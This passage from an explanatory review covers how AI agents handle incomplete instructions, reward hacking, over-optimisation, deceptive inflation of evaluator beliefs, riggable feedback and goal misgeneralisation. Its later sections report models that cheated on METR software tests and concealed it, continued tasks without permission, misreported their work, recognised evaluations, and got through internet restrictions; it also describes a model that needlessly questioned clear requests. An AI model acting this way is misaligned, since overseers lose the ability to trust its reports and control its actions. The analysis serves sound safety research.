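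| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 36.8 | 31.8 | 44.4 | 46.3 | 1.7 |

Agents often did nothing, so the error rates are higher among runs in which they acted. In 56% to 68% of those runs, the agent went to the wrong target, went too far, or did both. DeepSeek-v4 had the most correct runs and also the most mistakes, because it acted in 83% of runs and hardly ever asked questions. It would have ranked first on a benchmark that counted only completed tasks.

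Uncertainty about the target hurt performance most. When the instruction named a unique object, agents acted in 71% of runs, and 68% of those runs were entirely correct. With the vaguest references, agents still acted in about 60% of runs, but 9% of those runs were entirely correct and 75% affected a wrong object. The share of all runs in which an agent acted entirely correctly therefore fell from about 48% to 5%.

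The test's design partly explains the low success rate. If "the old one" fits four branches and only one counts as correct, a guess will usually be wrong. How often agents guessed when they could have stopped is more informative than the success rate.

Vague intent did less harm. Among runs in which agents acted, it lowered the share that were correct from 51% to 29%. If the target is unique, an agent can often work out what the user wants done to it. Blast radius made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared ones, although a careful person would want to be surer before deleting something that others depend on.

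How often agents went too far varied widely with the type of system, from 16% of runs on release pipelines to 60% on deployment and traffic control and 77% on infrastructure. Changing a routing rule or a quota affects more than the object the user named. The 77% figure is less reliable because the paper lists seven infrastructure tasks in one place and refers to three in another.

Two of the three models were small, and real companies often require approval for risky commands. Ji and colleagues present their results as a stress test of agents working alone rather than a forecast of accidents.

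### Missing goals and missing restrictions

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) vary a wider range of information. They took 48 computer tasks, such as setting access permissions for a directory, and made versions in which the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints on what the agent may do were ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses, three times per version, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent completed the task and obeyed the constraints of the original version.

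| Instruction | Completed (%) | Obeyed constraints (%) | Succeeded (%) | Estimated success with questions answered (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Missing goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Missing context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
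| Missing constraints | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

Agents that weren't given a goal mostly failed to finish. Agents that weren't told the constraints finished as often as those that were, but every completed run broke an unstated rule, for instance by opening a protected profile. In these runs, the score measures whether agents anticipate unstated restrictions, which they almost never did, rather than whether they obey instructions.

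Nobody answered the agents' questions in these experiments. The last column estimates how well the agents would have done with answers. It replaces each run that contained a question with the same system's average result on the complete instruction. This generously assumes that one question would recover all the missing information. Even so, answers would barely help when constraints are missing, which implies that agents asked questions in only about 4% or 5% of those runs.

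An agent that doesn't know what to produce has a reason to stop, but one that hasn't been told about a restriction can carry on as normal. Similarly, agents in UnderspecBench asked questions more often as the target became less certain, but the blast radius hardly affected how often they asked. In both benchmarks, agents asked mostly about information they could see was missing. A missing restriction may do more harm, but agents see no gap to ask about.

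A system's success with complete instructions was a poor predictor of its success with incomplete ones. Two versions of GPT-5.6 had the highest success rates with complete instructions, but ranked fourth and fifth out of five across the incomplete versions.

### What answers are worth

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions, to find out what happens when somebody does reply. They removed one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing benchmarks and ran agents on the altered tasks to see whether the gaps mattered. Some gaps made the agents fail every time, while others were harmless because the agents could infer what was missing. The final set has 285 incomplete tasks.

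On 100 of these software-tool tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% without asking and 78% when it could ask. It had solved the complete version of every task, but the researchers had kept only tasks it could solve in at least one of three attempts, so part of the drop from 100% may be bad luck when it tried again.

Models differed greatly in how much they asked. On the same 100 tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, and each solved 32 more tasks with the tool than without. GPT-5.2 needed about 14 questions for each additional task it solved, while Sonnet needed about 6. On a set of programming tasks, GPT-5.2 benefited more. It asked in 81% of attempts and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet asked in 11% and did not improve.

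How a designer describes the user also changes how often an agent asks questions. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet either that the user was very busy or that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to help. The table shows the effect across 300 attempts, using a score for partial progress.

| What the agent knew about the user | Questions | Gain in score (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very busy | 124 | 16.7 |
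| No description | 186 | 23.3 |
| Working, but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Waiting to help | 266 | 25.6 |

The 62 additional questions from the first row to the second added 6.6 points, and the next 80 added only 2.3. Sonnet seems to have asked the more valuable questions first. Whether the later questions are worth asking depends on how much the user minds being interrupted, as in the carpet room.

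Vague wording can be harder for agents to handle than missing information. In one comparison, Pu and colleagues found that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make wrong assumptions confidently, while deleting the phrase sometimes made them notice that something was missing. This may help explain why, in *AM-Bench*, missing goals did more harm than ambiguous ones when nobody replied to the agent, but less harm in the estimate that accounts for replies.

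### Training models to ask better questions

A designer can improve an agent's questions without training the agent. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) has the agent rate, at each step, its confidence in the next action and its doubt about the request. The agent asks a question only if its doubt about the request is high enough. For example, a robot should ask if it can't tell which door its owner means, but try again if it only has trouble with the handle. In a household simulation where half the requests were incomplete, this method raised the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and unnecessary questions, by an average of 73% over an agent that reported a single confidence level.

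Training can reward a question for how much it reveals. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small language model to ask questions on behalf of a larger agent. If $x$ is the conversation so far, $Q$ the question, $A$ the answer and $G$ the user's true goal, written out in $L$ tokens (pieces of words), the reward is

$$R = \frac{1}{L}\left[\log P(G \mid x, Q, A) - \log P(G \mid x)\right].$$

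The reward is positive if the exchange makes the true goal more probable in the model's estimate, and 0 if the model asks nothing. An irrelevant question can make the true goal less probable, so the model does better to ask nothing than to ask one.

The trained questioner raised average success on customer-service tasks across five agents from 23.6% to 27.3%. It asked 1.2 questions per task but added only 0.3 steps overall, because clearer requests saved work later. An untrained model nearly five times its size asked twice as often and slightly lowered success. When the researchers forced the model to ask more, success rose at first and then levelled off or fell, perhaps because long exchanges distracted the agent.

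The gains are modest, and one of the two test sets has only 50 tasks. But the agent that Deng and colleagues studied most closely could have gained little more from clearer instructions. It succeeded 17.8% of the time with the questioner and 18% when it received the user's full intent at the start. Most of its failures had other causes.

Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, removed essential details from exam-style questions and trained a model with 7 billion parameters to ask for them. During training, the model lost 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for an irrelevant question, and gained up to 1 point for asking about the missing details. Its accuracy on incomplete questions rose from 33% to 62%. Some of this gain may come from added knowledge, since its accuracy on complete medical questions also rose, from 65% to 94%.

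On a separate test, the trained model asked clarifying questions about 94% of vague requests, up from 65% before training. But it answered only 62.5% of clear requests directly, down from 100%. The rates reported for clear requests are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests that there were only eight such requests and that the model questioned three of them needlessly. Eight requests are too few to measure the size of the problem. It arose because every training question had something removed, so the model had no practice at recognising a complete request.

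How often an agent asks for clarification also depends on its harness. In UnderspecBench, the same Codex model asked in 32% of runs in its own harness but in only 11% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after describing a plan. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex's own harness makes asking an obvious option.

### Simulated users and real ones

In every study where agents received answers, a language model played the user. The simulated user in *LHAW* has the original instruction and the information that the researchers removed. It replies at once, answers questions about the missing pieces, and otherwise tells the agent to use its judgement. A real owner may not have decided how much they mind mud until the robot asks, and may give a different answer next week.

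Training with simulated users can also teach a model bad habits. Deng and colleagues found that an overly helpful simulated user reveals the goal in reply to any question, so the model is rewarded even for vague questions. They therefore trained with a strict user that gave information only in response to specific, relevant questions. Real people fall somewhere in between. They often volunteer information that a vague question didn't ask for, and they sometimes misunderstand a precise one. Zhao and colleagues used the same language model to play the user, give rewards during training and grade the final test, so the model they trained may have partly learned to suit that judge.

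These experiments are good evidence that missing information causes failures, because the researchers removed it themselves and could compare the results with those from complete instructions. They are much weaker evidence of how well asking questions would work with people, and none of them measured a user's time or patience. If each reply took two minutes, a person would have spent about 28 minutes answering questions for each extra task that GPT-5.2 solved in *LHAW*, and about 12 minutes for each one that Sonnet solved. For some of those tasks, the person could have written a complete instruction in less time, if they had known what to include.

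## From the communicated goal to what the agent does

An agent can receive a good message and still behave badly. Suppose the owner of the carpet room trains a robot on comparisons between routes, and the trained robot muddies the carpet. The reward model may have overrated an unusual route, which the robot found. The owner may have judged the routes from a camera over the door that doesn't show the carpet. Or the reward may have been right, but the carpet was on the left throughout training and the robot learned to keep right. More comparisons might correct the overrated route, but they wouldn't make the carpet visible to the camera. A robot that has learned to keep right needs practice in rooms with the carpet somewhere else.

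### Errors in the learned reward

Reward hacking means getting a high measured reward without doing what the designers intended. It can happen with hand-written reward functions, as it did with the boat that circled the same targets, and with learned ones. A learned reward model scores some behaviour incorrectly, and training pushes the agent toward whatever scores highest, even when the score is high only because of an error.

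A reward model's low average error on recorded data does little to prevent large errors once an agent is trained on it. Suppose a reward model predicts the returns of 1,000 recorded trips. It is within 0.1 points on 999 of them but overrates one unusual trip by 50 points, so its average error is at most 0.15. A robot that maximises the predicted return may make the unusual trip every time, and the error is then 50 points on every trip. Training has changed which trips occur, so the average error on the recorded trips is no longer a good estimate of the error on the robot's trips.

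*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes two theoretical results that both show the risk of optimizing an imperfect reward function. In 2023, Banghua Zhu and two colleagues showed that a policy trained on the best-fitting reward model can fail where a pessimistic one succeeds, provided the comparisons cover the relevant answers well enough. A pessimistic method lowers its scores for answers on which there is little data. The other result, from 2022, calls a reward function unhackable if raising the measured return never lowers the true return. Apart from trivial cases, an unhackable reward function must rank all policies exactly as the true one does.

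Measuring how much damage the errors do requires knowing the true score, and asking people about every answer would be expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, then optimised a language model against the smaller models in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers and the procedure keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself.

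Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised policy has moved from the original one. Setting the original policy's true score at 0, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fitted well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constant $\alpha$ reflects how much optimisation helps at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the errors catch up. For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the true score develops like this:

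| Answers to choose from ($n$) | Distance from the original policy ($d$) | True score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The first ten answers bring most of the benefit, and after about 150 the search does harm. The smaller reward model's score keeps rising, so a designer who watches only that score will not notice the harm. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$, so the formula does more than fit the data used to choose it.

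Random errors alone would not produce the decline. Suppose the predicted score were the true score plus independent noise, with the true score and the noise both normally distributed and equal in variance. Half of any predicted improvement would then be real, so the true score would keep rising, though more slowly than the prediction. The actual errors must therefore behave differently, perhaps growing as the answers become less like those in the training data.

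Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher true scores. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its score peaked at almost the same distance and the gap between predicted and true scores was nearly the same. This is weak evidence against the idea that a more capable agent always exploits a flawed objective more severely, and it comes from only two model sizes and a modest range of possible behaviour.

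Methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model, also suffer from over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' answers with human-written ones, and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also described how often GPT-4 preferred the models' answers. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

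Designers can limit the damage by stopping early, which raises the question of how much optimisation a given amount of data will support. Aouad and colleagues answer it with a simple model. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers, so the most an agent can learn from them is which of those answers is best. If the true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected gain over the original policy is at most

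$$\Delta \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the largest KL divergence that the designer allows and $p$ is the share of all answers that suit a particular prompt. If every answer suited every prompt and $K$ were large, 600 comparisons would allow a gain of up to 3.8 standard deviations, and 300,000 comparisons a gain of up to 5.2. Collecting 500 times as much data raises the limit by about 37%.

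To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its comparisons. The highest true score that each could reach grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, even when noise changed about a third of the labels. Growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse. For the smallest reward models, plain $\log M$ fitted about as well, so the evidence for steeply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

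This suggests letting $K$ grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the data unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. The experiments involved selecting or reweighting answers that a language model had already written, so nobody has yet confirmed the rule for full policy training or with human judges. The calculation also assumes that the judge's preferences are correct, which requires the judge to know what the agent did.

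### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider an agent that installs software for a user while an evaluator reads the log. The agent can suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention a package, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or tried, failed and hid the error.

Suppose that skipping the package is worth 0 to the evaluator, a failure with a visible error −2, and a hidden failure −5. An evaluator who thinks there is a 20% chance that a silent log conceals a failure will value a silent log at −1, which is better than the −2 for a visible error. Suppressing errors doesn't change how a successful installation looks, so it never makes the log look worse. An agent trained on this evaluator's comparisons will learn to hide its errors. Hiding them would stop benefiting the agent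 only if the evaluator put the chance of a hidden failure at 40% or more.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. An evaluator who suspects that silence means the agent skipped the job will prefer a log with proof, so the agent learns to print pages of detail that the evaluator would rather not read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and the behaviour in the first example deceptive inflation. They compare overjustification to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

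They prove that these are the only two ways for such training to go wrong, under certain assumptions. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected return of a policy and $J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)$ the return that the evaluator would estimate, on average, from what they see. If $E^+$ is the evaluator's average overestimate and $E^-$ their average underestimate, then

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi).$$

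Training on unlimited comparisons finds a policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$. Suppose this policy is not truly the best, and the policy that is has a lower $J_{\text{obs}}$. The trained policy then has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the truly best one, so its $E^+ - E^-$ must be larger. Either the evaluator overestimates it more, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimates it less, which is overjustification. The proof assumes that a given course of events always produces the same observations. "Deceptive" here describes the behaviour's effect, and the agent need not intend to mislead anyone.

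In this situation, more comparisons only teach the agent more precisely what impresses the evaluator. The designers could instead model what the evaluator believes after seeing each log, and allow for those beliefs when they interpret the comparisons. In four simulated cases, the ordinary method never found the best policy, while the corrected method found it three times, once by luck. The correction can fail because some information never reaches the evaluator. A successful installation looks the same with error messages on or off, so the comparisons reveal only the average value of the two. A reward function that gives a higher reward for suppressing errors can therefore fit the comparisons perfectly. Even this partial correction requires knowing the evaluator's beliefs, which will vary from person to person.

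### Feedback that the agent can steer

An agent that learns its reward function while it acts may be able to influence what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a child who asks a parent which career to pursue and adopts whatever goal the parent names. The mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Becoming a banker is easier, so the child can expect a reward of 10 with that goal and only 1 with the goal of becoming a doctor. A child who knows both answers in advance and wants to maximize reward will ask the mother. The child learns nothing new from her answer and has in effect chosen the goal.

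A robot that shares a home with three people could do the same by asking about mud only when the carpet's owner is out. The other two, who don't mind mud, would answer truthfully, and the robot would gain 4 points per trip by its own calculation.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process unriggable if the agent's actions can't change which reward function it should expect to learn on average. If $h$ is the complete history of actions and observations and $R_h$ is the average reward function that the agent learns from it, then

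$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \pi}[R_h]$$

must be the same for every policy $\pi$, and this must stay true from any point in the history onwards. The child's process fails this test. It would pass if the parents always agreed, because the child would then learn the same thing from either of them.

An agent can still exploit a process that passes this test. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent is normally rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch that swaps the two reward functions but not the sides. The agent has an even chance of either reward function whether or not it presses the switch, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that presses it will be rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger property. A process is uninfluenceable if the reward function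 depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but can't change.

Human feedback rarely has this property in full. An owner's answer about mud depends partly on when the robot asks, how it asks and what it has already done to the carpet. The agent cannot influence comparisons collected before training, such as those in Gao and colleagues' experiments. But Christiano and his colleagues had to keep collecting comparisons as their agents' behaviour changed. Designers may have to choose between outdated feedback and feedback that the agent can influence.

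### A different goal that fits the training data

Even a correct reward can produce an agent with the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the only reward was 10 for getting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the dangers skilfully, but it missed the coin and ran to the end of the level.

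Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The agent's abilities carry over to a new situation, but it uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. Getting the coin and going to the right-hand end had earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward didn't favour the coin. More levels of the same kind wouldn't have helped. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent practised on 100,000 different levels and still learned the wrong goal, because the coin was always at the right-hand end.

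In the 2021 experiments, the failure became less common the more often researchers placed the coin randomly during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that varying the coin's position within just the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to learn to reach coins anywhere in the level. But the researchers knew which coincidence to remove. Someone training an agent to do office work would have to guess which of the many regularities in the training tasks the agent might mistake for the goal.

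The *CoinRun* paper reports a method that let an agent keep learning on the changed levels without further reward information, after which the agent pursued the coin. An agent can learn from the changed levels that the coin and the right-hand end are separate things, but not which of the two the designers cared about, so something else in the method must favour the coin. This resembles the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann argued an agent needs before it can infer a goal from behaviour.

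One way to distinguish misgeneralisation from reward hacking is to score the bad behaviour with the training signal. The CoinRun agent would score 0 for running past the coin, while an agent that hides installation errors would score well with its evaluator. This test is harder to apply to a commercial language model because outsiders seldom have access to its training rewards. If a model's answers are too long, for example, the reward model could be overrating length, evaluators could be associating length with effort, or the model could have learned length as the simplest pattern in its data. The 2024 study of direct training found some support for the last explanation. Smaller models, and models kept closer to their starting point, relied more on simple features such as length.

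### Whether language models already understand human values

Much of the early concern about communicating goals was that people's values are hard to write down. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023) argues that people should change their minds about part of the problem now that language models can discuss those values fluently. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally followed people's intentions rather than their literal words. Barnett took this as a sign that it was probably on the way to identifying human values about as well as people do.

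His argument is about having human values in a form that people can use. He stresses that he isn't accusing MIRI's researchers of predicting that AI systems would never understand those values. An alien scientist might understand them perfectly and give nobody access to that knowledge. GPT-4, by contrast, would answer when asked how good an outcome was, so in principle its answers could serve as the objective that designers had been unable to write.

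Soares had already given the standard reply, that knowing what people want differs from wanting it. Barnett's critics added a reason to expect an agent to do the first without the second. Training corrects false beliefs whatever the agent's goal is, because they tend to produce false predictions, but an unintended goal may never produce a mistake that training can detect. The CoinRun agent had to know its levels thoroughly to earn any reward, but it earned full reward with the wrong goal.

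Barnett accepts the distinction between knowing values and caring about them, so this reply doesn't refute him. He claims that specifying values has turned out to be easier than many people expected. If he is right, the remaining problem is getting an agent to act on the specification, which could still be the harder one.

The two sides also mean different things by human values. If human values are what people say when asked, then a model that answers about as well as a person has nearly captured them. Some of Barnett's critics mean what people would want after idealised reflection, and nobody can check a model's answers against that. In the discussion that followed, critics faced a reasonable challenge to name a judgement about values that ordinary people can make but language models still couldn't make by, say, 2028. If ordinary people can't meet the higher standard either, a model's failure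 to meet it is little evidence that the model is a worse judge than the people it serves.

Over-optimisation is a better reason for caution. People mostly ask language models about ordinary outcomes, and a model can answer those questions well while being wrong about strange outcomes. An optimiser that used the model's answers as its objective would search for the outcomes the model rated highest, which could include the model's worst mistakes. Gao and colleagues' smaller reward models were also useful for rating ordinary answers, but their errors became harmful as optimisation went further. Barnett's evidence is therefore more reassuring about an assistant that does familiar tasks than about a powerful system whose only goal is defined by a language model's answers.

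### Cheating on tests and exceeding permission

The behaviour of newer models partly tests whether models that can state human values also act on them. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that the model completes half the time. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the model exploited bugs in the testing setup and obtained solutions that were meant to stay hidden, then tried to conceal what it had done.

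R&D World gives the estimates that resulted from different ways of treating the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (confidence interval from 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that leaving out the cheating removed data from some of the most informative tasks. The estimate therefore depends more on a decision about what the tasks were for than on the automated scoring. OpenAI's terms for the evaluation required its communications and legal teams to approve METR's post, though the published findings are still unflattering.

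If the model did try to cover its tracks, that is some evidence that it had information about what evaluators would object to, but it doesn't show how general that information was. Training that penalised visible cheating could have taught the model to conceal it, just as a careless evaluator teaches an agent to hide installation errors. A more direct test would be to describe the shortcut to the model in a separate conversation and ask whether the people setting the task would accept it. If the model says no but takes the shortcut when given the same task, it knows the rule, though it might have failed to apply it in the middle of a long task. METR's usual rule covers taking advantage of loopholes as well as breaking rules, so some of its cases could involve loopholes that the instructions never ruled out.

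On 28 September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In OpenAI's tests, the model sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking for permission, and at times tried to use external tools or services when this could be unsafe.

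OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and avoiding "laziness", so that it keeps going when a task becomes difficult, in an interview quoted in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness but got worse at staying within scope. Both changes can come from the same tendency to continue past obstacles. Similarly, the agent in UnderspecBench that acted most often had the most correct runs and the most mistakes.

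Several explanations fit this behaviour. The users' requests may have left the limits unclear. Training may have rewarded finished work without checking how the model finished it. Or the model may have learned to persist on tasks where persisting was always acceptable, and then persisted where it wasn't, much as the CoinRun agent kept running right. Choosing between these explanations would require the instructions from the failed tests and the rewards from training. Calling the result a failure to understand human values, or a refusal to follow them, assumes that we already know which explanation is correct.

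OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. The company's safety report, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the new model and a lighter version, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work. OpenAI is investigating why, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Lang and colleagues' theory would predict such omissions if the people or models that judged the work relied mainly on the reports, but nobody has shown that this was the cause. The omissions show that a model can fail to pass on relevant information it has, but not whether it also represented the omission as something the user would mind.

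GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its scores harder to interpret. A model that has learned what evaluators approve of may behave well mainly when it detects an evaluation. Mowshowitz argues that if tests become more misleading, unchanged scores mean that developers are losing ground. That would follow only if the tests increasingly made the model look better than it is, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

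OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems after one of its agents got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access. Such a restriction can work even if no one knows whether the agent misunderstood its limits or disregarded them.
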